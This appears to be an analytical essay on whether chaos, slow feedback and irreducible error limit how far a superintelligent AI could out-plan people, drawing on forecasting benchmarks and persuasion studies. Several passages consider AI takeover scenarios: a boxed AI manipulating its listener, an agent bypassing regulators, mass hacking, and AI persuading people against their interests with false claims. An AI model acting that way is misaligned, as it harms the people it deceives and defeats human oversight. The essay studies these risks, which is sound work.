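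Better instruments help surprisingly little. If a player can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error reaches the radius of a disk after about three bounces. Because the error grows about fivefold with each bounce, placing the ball a thousand times more precisely gains only about four more bounces. Getting from three bounces to 12 takes about a million times the precision. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that in all chaotic systems, the length of time that can be predicted grows only with the logarithm of the measurement precision.

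Weather is the classic example outside games. According to Heninger and Johnson, detailed simulations of the atmosphere are useful for about 10 days, after which they do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for the place and time of year. Some of a forecaster's error comes from poor data or weak methods. Irreducible error is the part that no skill or information available beforehand could remove, and in a chaotic system it eventually becomes much larger than the rest.

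People can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they can't predict its details. Nobody knows whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but an insurer only needs to know how often it rains there. Heninger and Johnson add that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, though, even the statistics change unpredictably.

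History may be chaotic too. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes a thought experiment from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Hitler, Stalin and Mao each began as a fertilised egg that might have been female. If they had been female, the 20th century would have gone very differently, but nobody can say how.

Chaos is a good argument against one kind of story about superintelligence. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives an example in which an AI confined to a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events, too complex for any human to follow, that ends with factories that can kill everyone. The plan would need exact predictions of many people's reactions, but chaotic activity in neurons typically becomes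 unpredictable in less than a second. Even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon behave differently from the original.

An agent can influence people without predicting what each of their neurons will do. A shopkeeper who halves a price can expect to sell more without knowing which customers will buy.

### Steering without predicting

Professional pinball players score highly by avoiding the parts of the board where the ball's motion is chaotic. According to AI Impacts, they catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it at a ramp that scores a lot of points and returns the ball to the flippers. AI Impacts also argues from the pinball calculation that a player can't plan a consistently successful strategy without predictions. But the limit of 12 bounces applies to predictions in one part of the board, and it doesn't limit the score.

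Chaos still matters if the goal lies in the chaotic region. A player who has to keep the ball among the three disks without touching it can't switch to a ramp. Similarly, an agent that wants to know the weather on a particular day next year can't plan around the chaos, though it can usually arrange not to need the answer, as a farmer does by installing irrigation.

Frequent corrections can also keep a chaotic system under control. Suppose the player can nudge the ball after every bounce and place it to within a tenth of a millimetre. The error grows to about half a millimetre on the way to the next disk, and the next nudge shrinks it again. The player can then keep the ball between the disks indefinitely without ever predicting more than one bounce ahead.

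Sometimes control doesn't even require observation. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over at the slightest disturbance. If a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough, however, it stays upright. For a small weight on a light rod of length $l$, the condition is roughly

$$a^2\omega^2 > 2gl$$

where $a$ is how far the pivot moves to each side of its middle position, $\omega$ is the frequency in radians per second and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A 10 cm pendulum whose pivot moves 1 cm each way needs about 22 shakes a second. The motor has no sensors and makes no forecasts.

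An agent can control something it can't predict if its actions have a strong enough effect. It also has to correct errors faster than they grow, unless a trick like the shaken pivot is available. A machine that adjusts a ball's path many times a second can do this easily. Controlling the weather by seeding clouds would be much harder, and AI Impacts notes that it would require new adjustments every day. In politics, feedback can take years. Chaos therefore limits an agent most when feedback is slow or the agent has little power to intervene.

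Critics of the chaos argument also say that if chaos made long-term success impossible, it would have ruled out human success as well. People live in a chaotic world too, and their neurons are unpredictable, but they still build companies and win wars. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that chaos makes planning useless. But it doesn't show how much better than people an agent could be, because people might already be close to the limit.

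*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues that there is no particular reason to think chaos and slow feedback limit every agent. Weather forecasting once relied mostly on guesswork and intuition, and modern meteorology made it far more accurate. An earlier forecaster might easily have mistaken errors caused by ignorance for errors that no one could avoid. Kahneman and Klein also describe poker and warfare as very uncertain but still rewarding skill, since good moves reliably improve the chances of success.

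### Would an AI make a better chief executive?

A more careful argument grants that planning works and claims only that extra intelligence adds little to it over long periods. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, set it out in 2022. In their terms, choosing shares to get the best return next week is a short-term goal, and so is designing a bridge or writing a piece of software. Maximising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal. They expect AI to surpass people at many short-term tasks, including engineering and hacking. Their argument runs as follows:

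1. Forecasts get worse as they reach further ahead, until a simple rule of thumb does as well as the most sophisticated model.
2. Beyond that point, more intelligence or computing power brings little improvement.
3. Strategies for companies and countries depend on forecasts in that range. Engineering mostly doesn't, because engineers can test a design before anyone relies on it.
4. AI will therefore have a much larger advantage over people as an engineer than as a chief executive.
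5. People will be able to use AI engineers too. A system with long-term goals would therefore have to compete against people with powerful short-term AI, and it might have no great advantage over them.

Barak and Edelman imagine a contest between two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. The human executive can judge an adviser's proposal to sell a product at a loss, because the gain in market share should come quickly. The all-AI firm might follow a plan that, like a queen sacrifice in chess, can be justified only by working through an enormous number of possible replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that such plans work well in the real world, where too many of the replies are unpredictable.

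This is plausible for a plan that has to be right from the start. If a plan depends on 20 predictions, each 90% likely to be correct, all 20 will be correct only about 12% of the time. But a capable agent would revise its plan after each surprise, as human executives do. The firm run by AI could start with a rough plan and correct it quickly, so it wouldn't need to see 20 steps ahead.

AI Impacts also corrects the second step. Finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them takes skill, so the best performance in a chaotic domain may still require a lot of intelligence, even though the benefit of adding more declines. AI Impacts agrees that the advantage may be smaller than people expect, but doesn't think the argument shows that it is close to zero.

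Another criticism is that chaos theory doesn't fit the growth of wealth and technology. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued this in the discussion of *AI will change the world but won’t take it over* on the forum LessWrong. Standard chaotic systems move within fixed bounds until no trace of their starting point remains, but wealth and technology have no such bounds on the relevant timescale and have long kept growing. The reply to Kosoy was that a simple rule can capture such a trend, and what remains is noise that sophisticated models can't predict either.

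That reply may be right about forecasting, but a more capable agent would still have an advantage. Suppose two firms both follow the simple rule of reinvesting their profits. If better engineering lets one grow by 10% a year while the other grows by 7%, after 30 years the first will have grown about 17-fold and the second less than eightfold. The first firm gets a large long-term advantage from being slightly better at short-term tasks, and neither firm has to foresee anything 30 years ahead.

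### What Swedish test scores show

Barak and Edelman support their argument with data on Swedish men who took cognitive tests for the army. Average scores are in standard deviations above the mean for all the men tested, and earnings are in thousands of Swedish kronor a year.

| Occupation | Average score | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
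| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |

Doctors scored higher than the chief executives of large firms, who earned three times as much. Firms that pay executives this well have a strong incentive to choose them carefully. Barak and Edelman reason that if leading a company depended mainly on processing information, firms would choose leaders from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

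The data suggest that very high intelligence isn't the main thing firms look for, but firms could value it highly and still end up with these averages. Suppose a board wants someone in the top tenth for each of charm, stamina and industry knowledge. If these traits are unrelated, only one person in a thousand qualifies, so the board can't be very choosy about test scores. AI Impacts likewise suggests that a trade-off between intelligence and a trait such as charisma would explain the figures.

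The table also contains some evidence for the other side. Average scores rise steadily with firm size, and the largest firms presumably face the most complicated long-term decisions. Doctors' high scores may partly reflect competition for places at medical school, so they don't show how much intelligence the job itself requires.

Even if the Swedish data showed that intelligence makes little difference among human executives, they couldn't show what happens far outside the human range. They also don't measure speed or the ability to run many copies at once. Edelman later agreed that the comparison with chief executives might be the essay's weakest point.

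### Teams of people and machines

It is fair to compare an AI with long-term goals with people using short-term AI, since people would not face such an agent with only the tools of 2022. But it matters how much the people add to the AI they use. Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner would now be unnecessary.

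In business, human judgement may remain useful for longer. People may also prefer to deal with a firm that has a human in charge, which would give it a commercial advantage. But an executive who takes a day to approve each decision will slow down a firm whose AI engineers finish their work in minutes. If the executive starts approving everything unread, AI is effectively running the firm.

A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs to find only one brilliant strategy, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists. A commenter on LessWrong added that an agent with no advantage in long-term planning would choose a short, simple plan that relied on its better engineering skills instead, such as breaking into as many computers as possible.

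Barak and Edelman respond to the second point that people could use short-term AI to make their computers much harder to break into. The outcome would then depend on whether AI helped attackers or defenders more, which has little to do with chaos. Even if one brilliant strategy exists, the agent still has to find it, as with the 50 routes that experts had ruled out. Chaos makes a good long-term strategy harder to recognise in advance, but it gives much less protection against a short plan that an agent can test in private.

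### What has changed since 2022

Based on the training methods of the time, Barak and Edelman also expected powerful systems to learn mainly from short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word of a text. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from rewards, as AlphaZero did, but in 2022 the method had achieved little outside games and other simple settings.

They had a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. It will get through 100 steps about 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts, which leaves it almost no successes to learn from.

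Developments in 2025 and 2026 have made the first of these premises outdated. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1, a language model that learned much of its reasoning ability from rewards for correct final answers in mathematics and programming. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train agents on software tasks with many steps. It is therefore no longer true that reinforcement learning works only in simple settings, or that powerful systems learn only from short-term objectives.

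The mathematical obstacle remains, but better models can take more steps before failing. A model that has learned programming from text makes fewer fatal mistakes. If the chance of a fatal mistake falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, the model will complete 1,000 steps about 37% of the time. Developers can also check a program automatically and restart the task as often as they like.

Long-term strategy is much harder to train this way because nobody can rerun a company's last ten years. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. In the first results from their tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. These results fit Barak and Edelman's view that AI does best where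 people can quickly grade the work. They don't show that the gap is permanent, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with better models.

### Waiting for results

Slow feedback affects human experts too. The psychologist James Shanteau listed weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters among the experts who perform well, and intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and parole officers among those who don't. Weather forecasters face much the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right. An intelligence analyst may face a new kind of problem each time and never learn the answer.

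An agent in the analyst's job would have the same difficulty, though it could gather experience faster. A human executive might oversee only a few mergers in a career, but a thousand copies of an agent, each working for a different firm, could compare a thousand mergers. They would still need to wait several years to see how the mergers turned out, and lessons from one decade might not apply in the next.

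In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests treating this as a question of economics. He asks how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, which economists would call the marginal return to intelligence, and what else the task needs. Similarly, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots.

He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He lists several things that could still hold it back. Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, so greater intelligence might not help much until someone builds a bigger accelerator. Chaos, physical laws, and human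 laws and habits set further limits.

Waiting for experiments can limit how much time faster thinking saves. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, four for thinking and six for experiments. An agent that thinks 100 times faster cuts the four years to about two weeks, but the drug still takes just over six years. Thinking even faster could save at most those two weeks.

However, the six years may not be fixed. A more intelligent agent might choose better experiments, run more of them at once, or invent a way to replace slow animal tests with quick tests on cells. Amodei therefore expects intelligent agents to find ways around many of these limits over time, though not around the laws of physics.

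Amodei's example is CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. For most of that time, they apparently lacked the idea rather than an experimental result. Amodei thinks that having many more talented researchers could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold. This estimate rests on his judgement as a former biologist, and he runs a company that sells AI. But the CRISPR delay does show that slow experiments aren't always the reason a discovery takes a long time.

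Institutions can be slower than experiments. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will mostly determine how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI might find drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. They see this as a starting point for asking how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

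Amodei names many of the same obstacles as Kapoor and colleagues, including clinical trials, though they cite his essay as an example of the view that superintelligence will easily overcome such obstacles. Amodei and Kapoor's group disagree mainly about how quickly intelligence can get around these obstacles, and neither essay offers a way to measure that.

These institutional limits also depend on whether an agent respects them. Amodei points out that an AI with good values wouldn't want to break laws or harm people to get results sooner. An agent without such values might not wait for a regulator's approval. It would still have to wait for cells to grow and factories to produce parts, and it might need people's help. But people trying to stop it would have to work through courts, committees and governments, so slow institutions could delay them more than they delay the agent.

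## Do AI systems forecast and persuade better than people?

If chaos and slow feedback limit what anyone can predict, and the best human forecasters are already near that limit, AI systems should catch up with them and then stop improving. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a similar prediction in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They think AI can far outperform people, as it has in chess, only at the relatively few tasks where human limitations matter a great deal. At many other tasks, they think human error is already close to the irreducible minimum.

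They named two such tasks. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Researchers have since tested AI systems at both, though rarely in exactly the form they described.

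### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance isn't wrong just because it fails to happen. Researchers therefore score many forecasts and take the average. The most common measure is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

$$(f - o)^2$$

where $f$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a candidate an 80% chance scores 0.04 if the candidate wins and 0.64 if the candidate loses. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

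The Brier score also makes the idea of irreducible error precise. Suppose that an event has a 70% chance of happening, given everything that anyone could know beforehand. A forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and one who says 90% can expect 0.25. If $p$ is the best possible forecast, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

Skill can shrink only the second term. The first term is the irreducible error.

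Nobody can observe $p$. Suppose that a group of events all look 70% likely, but an overlooked statistic shows that half of them are 95% likely and the other half 45%. A forecaster who finds the statistic can expect a score of about 0.15, so 0.21 was the limit only for people who had missed it. When the best forecasters all get similar scores, they may have reached the real limit or may all be missing the same information.

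Superforecasters are the people who did best in large forecasting tournaments. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, described in a Hindustan Times article on AI forecasters, found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Much of the ordinary forecasters' error was therefore avoidable. The study can't show whether a better forecaster could improve on superforecasters in the same way.

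### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in their training data. A new round of 500 questions starts every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, and half are market questions, which come from websites where people bet on or forecast events. The two halves count equally.

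In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems had probably matched superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI. It splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models, and has another model weigh their reasoning to produce a final forecast. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

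The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for the comparison between Cassi's system and superforecasters. The superforecasters ranked first overall, but if the system were equally accurate, it would fall at least this far behind them by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The data don't show a clear difference in accuracy between these systems and the superforecasters, but they don't prove that the two are equally good.

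The human forecasts are also old. 39 superforecasters made them on a single day in July 2024, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data. The AI systems have answered different questions since then. ForecastBench adjusts for the difficulty of market questions by subtracting the market price's error from each forecaster's error. On the 57 market questions from 2024 with known answers, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. Cassi's adjusted score is −0.022, but on different, later questions.

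Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its complaint is reasonable. Its *Not So Fast* says that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise their answers. It adds that teams consistently beat individuals in controlled trials. This matters for Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, which specifically mentions teams.

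A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* made the opposite complaint, that it seems unfair to compare one model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's individual members. That is a fair point about a single language model, but Cassi's system combines several models.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the two-year-old baseline. It had published no results from that round by early December.

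### How much comes from the market price?

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price with each market question. A price of 36 cents for a bet that pays a dollar is already a forecast of 36%, so a system can get a respectable score by copying the price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

Dominus calculated how many points copying is worth on the Brier Index, which converts a Brier score $B$ to $(1-\sqrt{B}) \times 100$. Perfect forecasts score 100, and always saying 50% scores 50.

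| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the given price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median, from 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Without seeing the market price, the benchmark's own models did little better than someone who always says 50%, and when given the price they did worse than if they had simply copied it. About three-quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no better than copying the price would have. Dominus also compared each of 527 entries with the market. After adjusting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better.

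Cassi and the superforecasters come closest to beating the market. Each does beat it if its result is tested on its own, which Dominus considers fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Both had access to market prices, so that access doesn't make the comparison between them unfair. But the results can't show how well Cassi's system would forecast an event that nobody was betting on, and many of the questions that matter to a general or a chief executive are about such events.

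The Financial Times made a different comparison, using US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market prices, while superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance when the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but their Brier score was less than 0.01 better than the market's. If the Fed had left rates unchanged, they would have scored 1, the worst possible result. A few successes like this are weak evidence of better judgement.

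### Bots against professionals

FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by the forecasting website Metaculus, avoids two of these problems. Bots and professional forecasters answer the same new questions at the same time, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave 297 questions to 173 bots and 99 of the same questions to ten of its professionals, called Pros. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date.

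Metaculus combined the ten Pros' forecasts into one and did the same for ten bots. It picked the bots by their results on questions the Pros didn't answer, so that lucky guesses on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the full series of scores, where a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
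|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability for it. If the Pros gave the actual outcome 70%, a score of −20.03 means the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 69.8%. The large gap between the bots and the Pros almost disappeared within about a year.

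Individual Pros still do better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. Combining a few bots' forecasts may help, because some of their mistakes should cancel out. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team and a team of the top ten bots scored −1.25, but the results were too noisy to show that the bot team was better than the single bot. Teams of 30 or more bots did worse than the top-ten team, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

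FutureEval is the best of these tests because both sides face the same questions under live conditions. However, the Pro "team" is a statistical average of ten people's forecasts, so it doesn't show how well they could forecast if they argued with each other. The questions also range from sport to cryptocurrency, so an overall draw could hide a human lead in geopolitics.

### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems finished second and fifth. Metaculus forecasters had given a bot a 15% chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system, and it beat four startups that had raised over $15 million between them.

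A cup with about fifty questions involves a lot of luck. Only two of the ten best human entrants from the spring cup were in the top ten again midway through the summer cup. Some of the world's best forecasters don't enter. The contest also rewards whoever is closest to the right answer for longest, which should favour a program that can check the news at any hour.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*), though he compares their tournament successes to exhibition matches. He used to believe that forecasting depended on judgement people get from living in the world, but now thinks people often use judgement as a substitute for analysis they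 don't have time to do. Preseen's agent does that analysis, and has read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents for one question and followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travel plans for another.

The most spectacular results probably come more from speed than from better insight. A person might need hours to find one mispriced bet, while a bot can look through hundreds of markets a week. One of Preseen's developers used a bot to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The developer didn't expect to repeat this, because the bot had already taken most of the easy profits. The result is also probably not typical, since people rarely hear about the bots that lost money.

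Speed and low cost would matter to an agent even if its forecasts were no more accurate than a superforecaster's. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. The startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. At those prices, an agent could compare a thousand possible plans for less than it can cost to ask superforecasters about one.

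### Forecasts that a strategist needs

To compare plans, an agent has to predict what would happen if it carried out each one. Most questions in these tests ask only what will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute in late 2026, explains why questions about what would happen under a given plan are harder.

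A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, such as a recession if the Democrats win an election. The institute found in about 2025 that AI systems did much worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers expected gradual improvement but thought AI was behind the best superforecasters.

Even a good conditional forecast may not help someone choose an action. Suppose voters turn to the Democrats because the economy is already weak. A recession is then more likely if the Democrats win, even if their victory does nothing to cause it. To choose well, an agent needs a causal forecast, which estimates the effect of the action itself. Nobody can rerun an election to check such a forecast, so the institute is testing AI systems on Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what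 happens. This lets them check causal forecasts, but only in a bounded domain.

Long-range forecasts are also hard to test. The Metaculus Cup covers only about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has the advantage over several years, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* invites AI agents to enter a contest of about 35 questions that resolve by the end of 2027, which will extend testing to forecasts about a year ahead.

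People could clearly forecast better on at least one subject, the progress of AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 forecasts from an earlier tournament and found that both superforecasters and subject experts had underestimated AI progress. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that, in a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028. AI systems matched that baseline five months after the survey was published.

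Errors that go in the same direction year after year are a sign that people could have done better. But they could all come from a single mistake about how quickly AI would improve, which would make them weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors. AI systems that make forecasts have also underestimated AI progress, despite their speed and wide reading.

### Changing people's minds

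In a typical persuasion experiment, researchers ask people for their opinion, have a person or an AI system argue with them, and ask again. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises one such experiment, which Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran with 900 participants. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4 with personal information about the people it was talking to was more persuasive than a human without that information 64.4% of the time. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants, so the experiment doesn't directly test Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, which is about trained people.

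*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used a much harder test. Its human persuaders ranged from 132 members of the British public to elite debaters. They had time to prepare, and the best in each group of experts could win up to £1,000. Some of the debaters returned for a second study after about eight hours of coaching, which included feedback on how persuasive they had been. The AI system, which was told to persuade people by giving them information, was still more persuasive than the experts.

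In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and giving it better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than tailoring arguments to the individual or using a bigger model. The same methods made the models' claims less accurate.

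AI's advantage in persuasion resembles its advantage in forecasting. It can produce many relevant facts, or apparent facts, faster than any debater can type. Text conversations suit this strength, and they prevent a human persuader from using tone of voice, facial expression or an existing friendship.

### Getting people to act against their interests

Kapoor and Narayanan were talking about people who act against their own interests, for example by handing over their savings or a company password. Someone who changes their answer about a tax policy after a ten-minute chat hasn't necessarily done that, and may have learned something.

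In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct answers in a quiz. A persuader, either a language model or a person with a financial incentive to succeed, tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The model persuaded participants more often than the human persuaders did, for both right and wrong answers. Participants earned less when the model argued for wrong answers.

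The quiz participants unknowingly acted against their financial interest because they believed false information, and they had only a small amount of money at stake. The human persuaders in the quiz had an incentive but no special training. The debating experiment used trained persuaders but tested them on opinions rather than costly actions, so neither experiment tested both parts of the prediction together.

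It is hard to guess how the results would change with higher stakes. People at risk of losing their savings can ask a friend, look things up or wait until the next day. But an AI system could also talk to someone every day for months and earn their trust. Studies of short conversations with strangers can't measure either effect.

People can also learn to resist AI persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants first played the part of a language model being trained, to learn how such systems work. An AI system then tried to persuade them in one of three scenarios, such as recommending a hotel. Their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower than those of untrained participants. If half of the untrained group were persuaded, about 37% of the trained group would be. The result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

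### A ceiling or a trend?

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, calls some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". That is premature for forecasting. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people, and so far it has roughly equalled them. Their general view of persuasion looks weaker than it did, because trained debaters evidently weren't close to the limit of how far a conversation can change opinions. Their specific claim about self-interest is still untested.

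Kapoor and Narayanan would expect parity in forecasting if people and machines had both reached the same irreducible error. Parity would also appear briefly if AI were overtaking people. The small change between the last two FutureEval tournaments, from −1.25 to −0.26, is weak evidence of a plateau, because one more season was unlikely to show which explanation is right. Astral Codex Ten puts the trend for bots at about 0.9 points a month. Even if that rate carried over to the contest with the Pros, bots would gain only 3.6 points in four months, which equals the spring tournament's margin of error.

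Another year of improvement at the same rate would put the bots about 11 points ahead, a lead that should be easy to detect in a tournament of 99 questions. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its Pros by mid-2027. A very small lead would be much harder to confirm, though it would hardly be meaningful. Metaculus would need about 1,300 shared questions, or 13 tournaments the size of the spring one, to cut the margin of error to one point.

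Comparing AI systems with each other would also help show whether people are near the limit of forecasting. If new models keep beating older ones on the same questions after passing the human level, people were not near it. If new models get much better at other tasks but stop improving at forecasting, a ceiling is more likely. Researchers would still have to check that the models weren't all missing the same information. Mantic already gives its system specialised, paywalled data. If additions like that keep improving the scores, the remaining error can still be reduced.

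A test of the prediction as Kapoor and Narayanan wrote it would have to use geopolitical questions and compare AI with teams of people who can talk to each other, update their forecasts and use simple software. It would be more informative about strategy if it included conditional questions, events a year or more away, and subjects with no market price to copy. Astral Codex Ten predicts that the general direction will be fairly clear within a year and the answer decisive within two.

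To test persuasion fairly, researchers could give participants $20 that they are free to keep, tell them plainly that giving it up will bring them no benefit, and have trained persuaders and AI systems try to persuade them to hand it over. If the AI systems consistently got more of the money, the second half of the prediction would be in doubt too.

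## What have AI systems found or done that experts did not foresee?

Forecasting contests measure how well AI systems predict events, but a strategist also has to come up with good courses of action. In 2026, AI systems found many solutions that experts had overlooked or believed impossible. The largest number came from mathematics, which, like chess, has fixed rules and a clear standard of success.

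### Multiplying large numbers

The school method for multiplying two whole numbers multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, so two numbers of $n$ digits take about $n^2$ steps. In 1960 the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov suggested that no method could do much better and challenged a seminar to prove it. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, proved the opposite, as Communications of the ACM recounts.

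Scientific American illustrates the trick with 12 × 34. The school method needs four small multiplications: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Karatsuba's needs three:

1. Multiply the tens digits: 1 × 3 = 3.
2. Multiply the ones digits: 2 × 4 = 8.
3. Add up the digits of each number and multiply the sums: (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21.

Subtracting 3 and 8 from 21 leaves 10, which is the sum of the two products that the method skipped. The answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers by repeatedly applying the trick to their halves takes about $n^{1.58}$ steps. For 1,000-digit numbers, that is roughly 55,000 steps instead of a million.

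In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that about $n \log n$ steps would be enough to multiply two $n$-digit numbers. Harvey and van der Hoeven, in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, found a method that achieves this. Science News' *Mathematicians may have found the fastest way to multiply huge numbers* reported that it might be the fastest method possible.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. One paper describes a way to multiply whole numbers in slightly fewer than $n \log n$ steps. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gives the new count as roughly $n (\log n)^{0.999\ldots}$, with about a dozen nines. The gain is tiny. With exactly a dozen nines, and ignoring constant factors, the new formula gives half as many steps as the old one only when $\log n$ is about 300 billion digits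 long.

Experts had thought no improvement was possible. David Harvey wrote in an October note on the algorithm that people had widely believed $n \log n$ to be the best possible. The blogger thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that this is probably the most shocking of the October results, because very few people would have predicted even a slight improvement.

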